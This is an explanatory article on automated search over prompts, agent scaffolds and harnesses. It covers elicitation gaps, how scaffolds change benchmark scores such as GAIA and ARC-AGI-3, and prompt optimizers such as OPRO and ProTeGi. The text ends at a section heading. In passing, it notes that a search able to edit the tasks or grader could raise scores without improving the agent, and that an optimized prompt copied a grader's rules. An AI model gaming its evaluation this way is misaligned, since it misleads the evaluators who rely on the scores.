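# Automated search for prompts, scaffolds and agent designs

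## What surrounds a model, and how a search over it works

A large language model takes text in and puts text out. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls, cannot look anything up, and stops after a single reply. Developers therefore add written instructions, tools, storage for intermediate results, and a program that calls the model repeatedly until it finishes a task. These additions are the model's scaffold, and the model and scaffold together make up an agent. Many papers from 2026 use the term "harness" instead of "scaffold". Engineers have written most scaffolds by hand, reading through failed runs and changing whatever seemed to cause the failures. In automated search, a language model instead writes new versions of the scaffold, and a program tests each version on a set of tasks and keeps the better ones.

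### Inside a small agent

For example, an agent that answers factual questions from a collection of documents might have a scaffold with four parts. The system prompt is an instruction, given to the model with every task, to base its answers on the documents. A search tool takes a query and returns the five closest passages. A step limit ends the run after ten calls to the model. An extraction rule submits whatever follows "Final answer:" in the model's last message.

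Suppose a question asks for the population of the archipelago to which a certain parish belongs. The program sends the model the system prompt, a description of the search tool and the question. The model writes a search request, and the program runs the search, adds the passages to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or uses up its ten calls. Any of the four parts can make the run fail. If the prompt gives no advice on follow-up searches, the model may keep searching for the parish instead of the archipelago. The search tool may cut a passage off just before the figure. The model may reach the call limit one call before it would have found the right document. And if the model writes "The population is" before the correct number, the extraction rule returns nothing and the agent scores zero, even though the model's answer was correct.

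One task in *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models improve scaffolds, starts from a working agent of about 130 lines of code, with three tools, a loop of 24 turns and a generic system prompt. The paper lists eight parts of this agent that a search could adjust: the prompt, the management of the model's context, the step cap, the policy on retries and timeouts, the tool descriptions, the answer extraction, the retrieval policy and the amount of reasoning. Commercial coding agents are much larger. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code has a system prompt of 4,100 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and another 8,700 tokens describing 18 tools. OpenAI's Codex has 6,100 tokens of prompt and 5,300 tokens describing 21 tools.

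The terms "scaffolding" and "harness" have no settled meanings. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the program that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and ends the run. It also records a broader use, in which the harness is everything except the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines this broad notion by function, as covering what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored, how the agent recovers from failures and when it may stop. The broad notion is the useful one for search because a bad extraction rule harms the small agent as much as a bad instruction does.

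### Elicitation, and a gap that nobody can measure directly

Elicitation means getting a fixed model to show the ability it has. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. Most accounts also include fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself through further training.

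The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score as tested and the best score that some feasible elicitation would reach. If the small agent answers 40 percent of its questions, and a better combination of prompt, tool, limit and rule would bring the same model to 65 percent, the gap is 25 points. An evaluator can measure the first score but not the second, because nobody can try every possible scaffold, and the best one found so far may be far from the best there is. Any search therefore gives only a lower bound on the gap, and that bound is itself an estimate because scores are noisy. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration.

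What counts as "feasible" is also uncertain, so the size of the gap depends on whose effort and budget the evaluator has in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, bases the right amount of elicitation on what a motivated bad actor would do, but acknowledges that there is no clear point at which to stop, because some further improvement will always be possible.

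Inspecting failed runs can help, but the record of a run may not show whether the model or its tooling caused the failure. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, separates "spurious" failures, such as a bug that truncates the task instructions, from "real" failures with no obvious fix. A real failure may come from a limit of the model, or from crude tooling where the ideal tool would be laborious to build or even to identify. METR calls these categories informed guesses and had not tested them.

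An early attempt to measure the gap ran into the same difficulty. METR (2024) spent considerable effort on prompts, tools and a trained model for choosing among actions, and raised a GPT-4 agent's score from 30 to 38 percent on 195 tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. METR thought its estimate of the gain might be too high, because it had picked tasks partly for how well they distinguished such agents, or too low, because it had left many obvious techniques untried. One team got this result with GPT-4 and a limited list of ideas, so another team, or a program, could find larger gains.

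### The problem in symbols

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, state the search problem in one line. With *t* for a rollout, it reads:

$$H^{*} = \arg\max_{H}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X},\ t \sim p_M(H,x)}\ r(t,x)$$

*M* is the target model, whose performance the search tries to raise. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. *H* is a scaffold, which for the small agent means one particular choice of prompt, search tool, step limit and extraction rule. *x* is a task, here a single question, drawn from the distribution 𝒳 of questions the agent will face. *t* is a rollout, one complete run from the question to the submitted answer. *p_M(H,x)* gives the probability of each possible rollout when *M* works on *x* under *H*. It is included because a model's output is partly random, so the same agent can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on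 another. *r(t,x)* is the score from the grader, the test or judge that assesses a rollout, and is 1 if the submitted answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. 𝔼 is the average over tasks and rollouts, and "arg max" selects the scaffold with the highest average, *H\**. The elicitation gap is hard to determine because nobody knows what *H\** looks like.

Two features of the formula shape all the methods. First, *H* consists of text and code, so a search has no gradient to follow and must write candidates and try them. Second, the average is over infinitely many possible rollouts, so a search has to estimate it from a sample. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate by a single rollout on each of 256 tasks. For an agent that is right half the time, this estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is larger than many real improvements to a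 scaffold.

### One loop

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that prompt optimizers, program-evolution systems and scaffold searches all run the same basic cycle. A model writes candidates, an evaluator scores them, and a selection rule determines which ones the next round builds on.

The search starts from a seed, a first prompt or scaffold that is often deliberately plain. For the small agent, the seed is the version described above; suppose it answers 40 of 100 questions. An optimizer model then receives the results and proposes changes. The optimizer may be a different model from the target. For example, Lee and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write scaffolds for models including the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The optimizer may also be the target model itself, as in *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

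The optimizer model may detect from the failed runs that the agent keeps repeating its first query, and write a prompt that addresses this. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a question-answering system much like the small agent. The seed prompt for the follow-up search was one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimized prompt fills most of a page. It includes a warning against paraphrasing the original question, and advice to name the wider region in the next query when the question is about that region but the first passage gives the population of a small parish.

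The new version is called a candidate. The program runs it on the search set, the tasks whose scores guide the search, and the grader scores the rollouts. Suppose the candidate scores 46 out of 100, and the program keeps it and builds the next proposal on it. A later candidate with a longer step limit scores 45, so the program drops it. The cycle repeats until the search ends. The program then runs the winning candidate once on the held-out set, a group of tasks not used in the search.

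That last step is a safeguard, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. If forty candidates were equally good and each score had an independent error of 3 points, the top score would on average be six or seven points above their true level. In most of Ursekar and colleagues' runs, the submitted scaffold's final test score was lower than the best score seen during the search, though they could not tell whether selection or a mismatch between the two sets of tasks caused the drop. They express improvement as normalized gain, the share of the distance from the seed's score to a perfect score that the final candidate covers. An agent that goes from 40 to 55 percent on the held-out set has a normalized gain of 15/60, or 0.25.

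Researchers often divide the search set in two. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses one half to find failures for the optimizer model to analyze and the other to choose among the revised prompts, and keeps separate questions for the final test. *StarHarness* (2026) similarly gives the proposer no access to the tasks used for selection. Both halves belong to the search set because both influence the outcome. The labels in papers can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues call one of their splits "held-out", and the optimizer model never reads its traces (the records of prompts, tool calls and outputs), but the program uses its scores in every round to accept or reject edits. The algorithm in Kim and colleagues' paper returns whichever model and scaffold did best on the test set. Neither final score is a clean measurement on untouched tasks.

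### Four choices that separate the methods

**What the search may edit** ranges from the wording of one prompt, as in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, to the several prompts of a multi-step system in GEPA, to the whole program in Meta-Harness. A search confined to the small agent's prompt could not repair its extraction rule and could only try to get the model to answer in the expected format. Kim and colleagues have some evidence that searching more than the prompts helps. They alternated between training small models and searching over scaffolds, and searching the wider scaffold beat searching the prompts alone by 4 to 13 points in three domains. A wider search also produces more candidates that crash, and it can raise scores just by using more compute, for instance with a higher step limit. The search must not be able to edit the target model,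 the tasks or the grader, or it could improve the score without improving the agent.

The **feedback that the optimizer model receives** can be just a single number. From a score of 46 out of 100, the model can infer little about what to change. With traces, it might find that in 20 of the 54 failures the agent had the right answer in the wrong format, which points to the extraction rule. Agrawal and colleagues add any text that the grader produces while scoring, such as compiler error messages. Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier methods worked with between 100 and 30,000 tokens of feedback per step, while a single evaluation in their own setting can produce 10 million. That is far too much to read at once, so their optimizer model searches the stored files for what it needs.

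A **rule for choosing which candidates to keep** has to balance caution against variety. *StarHarness* keeps a candidate only if it improves the average on the selection tasks, and otherwise reverts to the previous version. Zhang and colleagues require that neither of their two splits gets worse and at least one gets better. Always building on the single best candidate can leave the search stuck, so GEPA also keeps candidates that do best on particular tasks, even when their average is lower, because they may have solved something that the candidate with the best average cannot.

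The simplest way to decide **when to stop** is to fix the number of rounds. The prompt search in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* runs three, and a typical run of Meta-Harness has about twenty, with about sixty candidates. GEPA stops when it has used up a budget of rollouts. One version of the method of Kim and colleagues runs at least six rounds and stops after two without a new best score. All these limits exist because testing candidates takes a lot of compute. One candidate for the small agent, tried on 100 questions, can take 1,000 calls to the target model. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* argues that searches over large populations of candidates are a poor fit for a scaffold that an individual user has put together, because every candidate requires another full run of the agent.

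### How this differs from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can pursue the same average score by changing the model. Kim and colleagues write expected reward as a function *J(θ, h)* of the weights *θ* and the scaffold *h*. Fine-tuning changes *θ* and keeps *h* fixed, while scaffold search does the reverse. To fine-tune the small agent as they do, a developer would collect rollouts that ended in a correct answer and adjust the weights to make such rollouts more probable. Scaffold search instead produces text or code that a person can read, edit or delete. It also works on models that outsiders can reach only through a paid service. Agrawal and colleagues give this as one motive for their method, since many developers cannot fine-tune the largest or best models.

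Scaffold search and fine-tuning are not interchangeable, though. Kim and colleagues found that, for a model with 2 billion weights, scaffold search alone matched the best fine-tuning result on a question-answering task and used far fewer rollouts. On mathematics, the same search barely helped until they had fine-tuned the model slightly. A failed scaffold search is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because anyone who can change the weights may still bring it out by fine-tuning.

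## How much a fixed model's score depends on its scaffold

A search can raise a score only if there are better scaffolds than the one it starts from. Comparisons of human-built scaffolds around the same model give a first estimate of how much the scaffold can change the score. The results range from no measurable difference to a gap of 80 percentage points, and much of that variation depends on how bad the worse scaffold was.

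### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a single scale. Five points on a mathematics test and five points on a reading test are not the same improvement, so they asked how much more training compute a plain model would have needed to do equally well. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute *C*, and some technique then raises its score to *p\**. If a model of the same family would need compute *C′* to reach *p\** without the technique, the compute-equivalent gain is

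$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing the small model's training compute more than 20-fold.

Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. An agent scaffold called LATS was worth more than a tenfold increase on a set of programming problems, although it made each problem about 80 times as expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues took all their scores from other papers, often the ones that introduced the techniques, and said they did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The survey is also weaker evidence about scaffolds than its overall results suggest,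 because many of the techniques involved fine-tuning and two of the three scaffolding entries had too little data to calculate a gain.

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source coding agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. All five used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but differed in prompts, workflow and tools. The best agent solved 147 issues, and the other four each solved between 102 and 119. Together the agents solved 184 different issues, but only 52 were solved by all five. The best agent therefore missed 37 issues that the same model had solved in another scaffold.

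The 15-percentage-point spread between the best and worst agents is a safer measure of how much the choice of scaffold mattered than the 37 issues, which Hao and colleagues treat as solvable with a better scaffold. Some of them probably are, but a model's output is partly random, and five runs of one unchanged scaffold would also solve more issues between them than any single run. One scaffold also might not be able to solve all 184, because an instruction that helps with one issue may interfere with another.

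### Three scaffolds and five models

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison on current models and registered the hypotheses in advance. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 139 questions from the two easier of its three levels, with three attempts at each question.

The simplest of the three scaffolds was ReAct, a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model writes a plan, carries it out with tools, and then checks the answer and can call for more work. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without any tools, then follows it in a fresh prompt.

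Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library could not read, which caused 314 runs of the Claude models to fail, all under the two planning scaffolds. The table therefore gives each gap between the best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, both with the failed runs counted as wrong answers and with them excluded.

| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, without failed runs | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, without failed runs |
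|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 has the largest gap, at 28 points: it answered 56 percent of the Level 2 questions with ReAct and 84 percent with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. The 14-point gap in the neighbouring column is too low if the fault was unrelated to question difficulty. The 28-point gap is too high if the fault occurred mainly on hard questions, which is possible because it arose when the agent fetched web pages.

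Starace predicted that the three strongest models would show smaller gaps than Sonnet and Haiku, reasoning that a capable model needs less help. The Claude models follow that pattern on Level 1 when the failed runs are excluded, but not on Level 2, and Starace concludes that the gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve". The data fit two explanations. A poor scaffold may waste more ability in a strong model than in a weak one once the questions are hard enough. Or the gap on Level 1 may be small only because strong models already answer most of those questions, which leaves little for a better scaffold to add.

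The Opus result needs a further qualification because ReAct also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Tools are part of a scaffold, so the 28 points are still a scaffold effect, but it is unclear how much of that effect came from planning. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's Level 2 scores with them differed by 1 point, excluding failed runs. The difference was about 4 points for Sonnet and GPT-5.5 and 11 for Gemini, while Haiku fell from 51 percent to 25 percent when it had to follow a plan fixed in advance. In this narrower comparison, Haiku, the weakest Claude model, was by far the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, which is closer to the prediction that Starace rejected.

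The small gaps for GPT-5.5 may be just noise, since none of the differences between its scaffolds were statistically significant. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, and a separate planning step may add less for a model that already plans while it reasons.

On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 and 6 for the two planning scaffolds, so more computation alone does not explain the better scaffolds' scores. Agents also recovered from tool errors less often under ReAct. Gemini with the planner-then-executor scaffold was the most accurate combination on Level 2, at 86 percent, and the cheapest, at 23 cents per correct answer, but the same scaffold was the worst of the three for Haiku.

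Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several agent benchmarks. On GAIA, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about a hundredfold. They also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores than models do, after controlling for price and benchmark. That result depends heavily on which scaffolds were in the data. Most ran on only one benchmark, which their designers may have fitted them to, and they were usually compared with a single general-purpose scaffold.

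### A scaffold that threw away the model's reasoning

The most striking recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score on the same games was 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The two best scores come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scored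 17.5 and 98.0 percent, a gap of about 80 points. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting.

OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier while investigating the poor results of a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the benchmark's official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later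 showed a gap in the same direction.

OpenAI had trained Sol to work with its earlier reasoning in view and already used both settings in its own products. So the improvement came from fixing a mismatch between the model and the test, which took knowledge of the model's training more than inventive design. ARC Prize used a plain scaffold because it wants to compare models under equal conditions and thinks a truly general system should be able to solve the games that way. It now publishes both scores.

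Readers can easily confuse the two conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that harness, so the new model accounts for about 55 points of the apparent jump and the scaffold for the other 37.

### General advice and fresh starts

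Much more generic changes than keeping a model's reasoning can also help. In June 2026, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to discover what kinds of poems a hidden judge scored highly. The agent wrote prompts for a smaller model, which produced the poems, and each score it requested from the judge used up part of a fixed budget. The researchers added a note with general advice on running experiments and an assurance that near-perfect scores were possible. They also changed the scaffold so that whenever the agent submitted its work, a fresh copy took over with a summary and all the earlier results. Together these changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget.

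Cruder ways of keeping the agent working were less effective. When the scaffold only instructed it to continue, the agent said in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of ideas, with more than half of the budget left on average. When the scaffold rejected any final answer given before 95 percent of the budget was used, the agent used up the rest by retesting old prompts.

The researchers could assure the agent that a near-perfect prompt existed because they knew it did, and a developer with a new problem usually doesn't know that. In one set of runs, the versions that regularly cleared the agent's context also used about 2.4 times as many tokens for the same number of scores. Some of the gain therefore came from the better scaffold getting the agent to think more.

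### Where the scaffold made little difference

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no sign that commercial coding agents easily beat a research group's plain scaffolds, even though companies put a great deal of work into the agents. METR compared them by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that proposes several actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one.

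METR repeatedly resampled its results to see whether the differences could be chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR then gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed. Its earlier trials with other Claude and OpenAI models had not shown major improvements either.

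These results do not prove that the scaffolds are equal. METR says its adaptations of the commercial agents were still rough, and that a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might have done better in that scaffold. Claude Code and Codex are also built to work with a user who checks in from time to time. METR's tasks have no user, yet GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help.

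Gundlach and colleagues saw exceptionally high scores for Claude models in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, one of the leaderboard's benchmarks. This seems to conflict with METR's result, but the two studies compared Claude Code with different scaffolds on different tasks. METR's default scaffolds already gave the model a working loop, and METR had chosen the one that suited each model better in preliminary tests. The large gaps on ARC-AGI-3 appeared when one scaffold took away something the model relied on. A search that starts from a scaffold like that can produce an enormous gain even if the final scaffold is no better than one a competent engineer would build.

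### The argument over an overhang

Researchers disagree about whether released models have a large "overhang" of abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. Those who think they do argue that companies rush on to the next model before they have explored the current one, and that people discovered much of what GPT-3 could do only after its release. They consider the fact that nobody can name an untapped ability today weak evidence against an overhang, because in three years people will know techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

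Sceptics answer that developers now train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which already brings out much of what scaffolds used to add, at least on tasks like those in training. They also say that many remaining failures, such as mistakes about the logic of an unfamiliar codebase, look like limits of the model. They argue that the overhang cannot be very large in practice if months of work on a scaffold improve results less than the next model does.

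One way to settle the matter would be to test whether the best models of a year ago could match today's if they had the best possible scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 allows a small version of this test over a shorter interval. With its reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, while Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games in the plainer harness. Astra scored higher even though the comparison probably favours Sol, which had done worse on the semi-private games than on the public ones in the official scaffold. However, this covers only one benchmark and one repair to the scaffold, and a longer search might have raised Sol's score further.

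Even some sceptics accept that models may have more unused ability in messy work without clear measures of success, such as running a small business, because developers have put less effort into training and scaffolds for it. Automated search is also difficult for such work, because it needs a reliable grader to compare candidates.

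## Searching for the wording of a single prompt

The narrowest kind of search changes the text of one prompt and leaves the model, tools and control code as they are. Five methods from 2022 and 2023 established how to do this. They differ mainly in the input the optimizer model gets before it generates the next prompt.

Suppose a letting agency wants a model to pick out the urgent messages from its tenants. The seed prompt is "Is this message urgent? Answer yes or no." The search set is 20 messages that the agency's staff have labelled. With the seed prompt, the target model's answer matches the staff's label on 13 of them.

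### Proposing instructions and ranking them

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. The optimizer model reads a few inputs with their correct outputs and writes an instruction that would explain them. For the letting agency, it would read perhaps five labelled messages and write something like "Answer yes if the tenant describes a danger." The optimizer model does not see the target model's mistakes. The program collects many of these instructions, tests them all on a small part of the search set, drops the low scorers and tests the rest on further examples. The score can be the share of correct answers or the probability that the target model assigns to the correct answer, which distinguishes between prompts even when they get nothing right.

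With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, APE's instructions averaged 0.810 across 24 short language tasks, compared with 0.749 for human-written instructions. Both averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Zhou and colleagues also tried extra rounds in which the model wrote variations on the best instructions. The typical candidate improved, but the best one tended to stay the same, so they left these rounds out by default.

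*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OPRO, a method that repeatedly asks an optimizer model for better instructions. The model reads the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores on the search set, along with three example questions. It then writes a new instruction meant to score higher. The program requests eight of these at each step, scores them and updates the list. For the letting agency, the list might show the seed prompt with a score of 65 and a version that mentions danger with a score of 75. The list includes no explanation of the difference, so the optimizer model has to infer what works from the instructions and their scores.

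OPRO's best-known result comes from testing PaLM 2-L, a Google model, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model solved 34.0 percent of the problems with no instruction, 71.8 percent with "Let's think step by step", a phrase from earlier research, and 80.2 percent with OPRO's "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". The last figure is probably a little high, because Yang and colleagues chose which instructions to report by their test scores. Google had not yet trained this version of PaLM 2-L to follow instructions, which may be why a few words made such a difference. With text-bison, a related model that had been trained this way, the score rose only from 56.8 percent with no instruction to 68.5 percent with the best instruction OPRO found.

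A stronger optimizer model did not reliably find better wording. On both targets, GPT-4's best instruction scored lower than those of the other three optimizer models. PaLM 2-L reached 79.9 percent with "Break this down," a phrase it had written for itself. Small models, however, seem to struggle as optimizers. *Revisiting OPRO: The Limitations of Small-Scale LLMs as Optimizers* (2024) repeated the GSM8K search with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and with Gemini Pro.

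### Turning mistakes into criticism

OPRO gives the optimizer model each prompt's score but not the wrong answers behind it. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method that uses the wrong answers. ProTeGi runs the current prompt on a batch of examples and collects the errors. From the prompt and a few of these errors, the optimizer model writes a criticism of the prompt. In a second call, it receives the criticism as well and writes a revised prompt. Further calls paraphrase the revision in case another wording does better.

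Suppose that, in this invented case, one of the letting agency's seven errors is answering no to a tenant who writes, "No rush, but there's a smell of gas on the stairs", and another is answering yes to a tenant who writes, "I need the gym opening hours RIGHT NOW!!!" The optimizer model might write, "The prompt leaves 'urgent' undefined, so the answers follow the tenant's tone instead of the problem." It might then revise the prompt to "Answer yes if the problem could injure someone or damage the building within a day, however calm or upset the tenant sounds. Otherwise answer no."

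The revised prompt scores 17 out of 20. It corrects five of the seven errors but makes a new one on a message from a tenant locked out at midnight, which the staff had also labelled urgent. The gain could be luck. If an edit with no real benefit were equally likely to fix or break each of the six answers that changed, it would do at least this well about one time in nine.

New errors like the one with the locked-out tenant are a known weakness of this approach. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) notes that a revision that fixes the selected errors may leave others in place or spoil answers that were already right. ProTeGi therefore develops several prompts in parallel. In the published experiments, it kept the best four after each round and gave more test runs to promising candidates.

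The target model was GPT-3.5, and the tasks were to detect hate speech, fake news, sarcasm in Arabic and attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. On average, ProTeGi improved F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 15.3 percent over the starting prompts and by 3.9 percent over an APE-style search. These figures are somewhat generous because the reported score is the best that any of the final prompts achieved on the test set.

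Pryzant and colleagues call the written criticism a "gradient", after the calculation that guides the training of a model's weights. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023), whose method builds on ProTeGi, accepts the analogy and describes OPRO as closer to learning from examples in the prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) rejects it in the title. A real gradient is calculated from the error, whereas a criticism is a guess about the cause, and only a test run can show whether acting on it helps.

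### Breeding prompts

EvoPrompt (Guo et al., 2023) keeps a population of prompts and varies them with two operations borrowed from biology. In crossover, the optimizer model reads two prompts and writes a child that combines them. In mutation, it reads one prompt and writes an altered copy. The program scores the new prompts and keeps the better ones. For the letting agency, one parent might be "Answer yes if someone could get hurt" and the other "Answer yes if the problem cannot wait until the office opens." A child that calls for a yes in either case would cover both the gas smell and the locked-out tenant, even though the optimizer model had read about neither.

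Promptbreeder, by Fernando and colleagues (2023), also evolves the instructions for changing prompts. Each prompt in the population comes with a mutation instruction, such as "Rewrite this rule for someone in their first week at the agency." The optimizer model reads both and writes a new prompt. Sometimes it rewrites a mutation instruction instead. Mutation instructions are not scored themselves and survive only if the prompts they produce do well.

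### What better wording still gains

GSM8K, the benchmark behind OPRO's best-known result, has little room left for improvement. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) collected optimization logs from five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. The models averaged 97 percent accuracy on GSM8K and a similar arithmetic test before optimization, so better prompts could add at most 3 points on average.

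Chess puzzles leave more room for improvement. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimizers on eight target models. Every search started from a one-sentence prompt asking for the best move. The table gives the percentage of the 559 held-out puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

| Target model | Seed prompt | Best optimizer | Significant gain? |
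|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | no |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | no improvement | no |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 | no |

The two models with the best starting scores did not improve measurably, and neither did GPT-4o Mini, the weakest, so strength alone does not explain which models improved. Luna and Muse Spark wrote about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens per move, compared with 14 for Flash Lite. Models that already reason at length may benefit less from advice on how to approach a position.

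Most of Flash Lite's gain did not come from wording either. A method that only added solved puzzles to the prompt reached 33.2 percent. One that only rewrote the instruction reached 29.1 percent, and its results varied so much between runs that the gain was not significant. Lesort and colleagues did not adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons, so some of the two-point gains may be chance. When the three strongest of the models that gained played short games against a chess engine, their moves were not significantly better.

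In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested the reasoning model Qwen3.8 Flash on questions that require expert knowledge. On 190 graduate-level science questions, it scored about 87 percent with a plain prompt, and GEPA, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, ran for 28 rounds without accepting a revision. On a selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the model answered only about a tenth of the questions correctly, yet no optimizer helped. Yang and Li conclude that a prompt can correct a misunderstanding about the task or the answer format, but cannot supply missing knowledge or prevent a length limit from cutting off an answer.

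GPT-6 gained much more on a financial analysis task, where GEPA raised its score from 0.70 to 0.84. About a quarter of that gain came from a section of the prompt that copied the grader's rules, and Yang and Li attribute the rest to clearer instructions about accounting terms and the order of calculations. The evidence is thin, because their default test had only 20 examples and the paper also gives the optimized score as 0.89. Still, it is plausible that even a very strong model benefits from prompt optimization when a task has conventions it could not have guessed.

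*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found a clearer relation between model strength and the gain from rewriting the prompt when models had to follow many instructions at once. It used a program to rewrite the prompt rather than searching through many versions. With 20 instructions, rewriting raised the share that GPT-5-mini followed from 20 to 32 percent and the share that a Gemini model followed from 45 to 50 percent. For a Claude Sonnet model, the strongest of the three, the share fell from 63 to 56 percent, but this loss disappeared when results for all numbers of instructions were pooled. The weakest models tested gained little, much like GPT-4o Mini at chess.

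Small models can still gain a good deal from prompt search. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) used a search that learns from errors to improve on the starting prompts by up to 11 points with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### When a search cannot tell good prompts from bad

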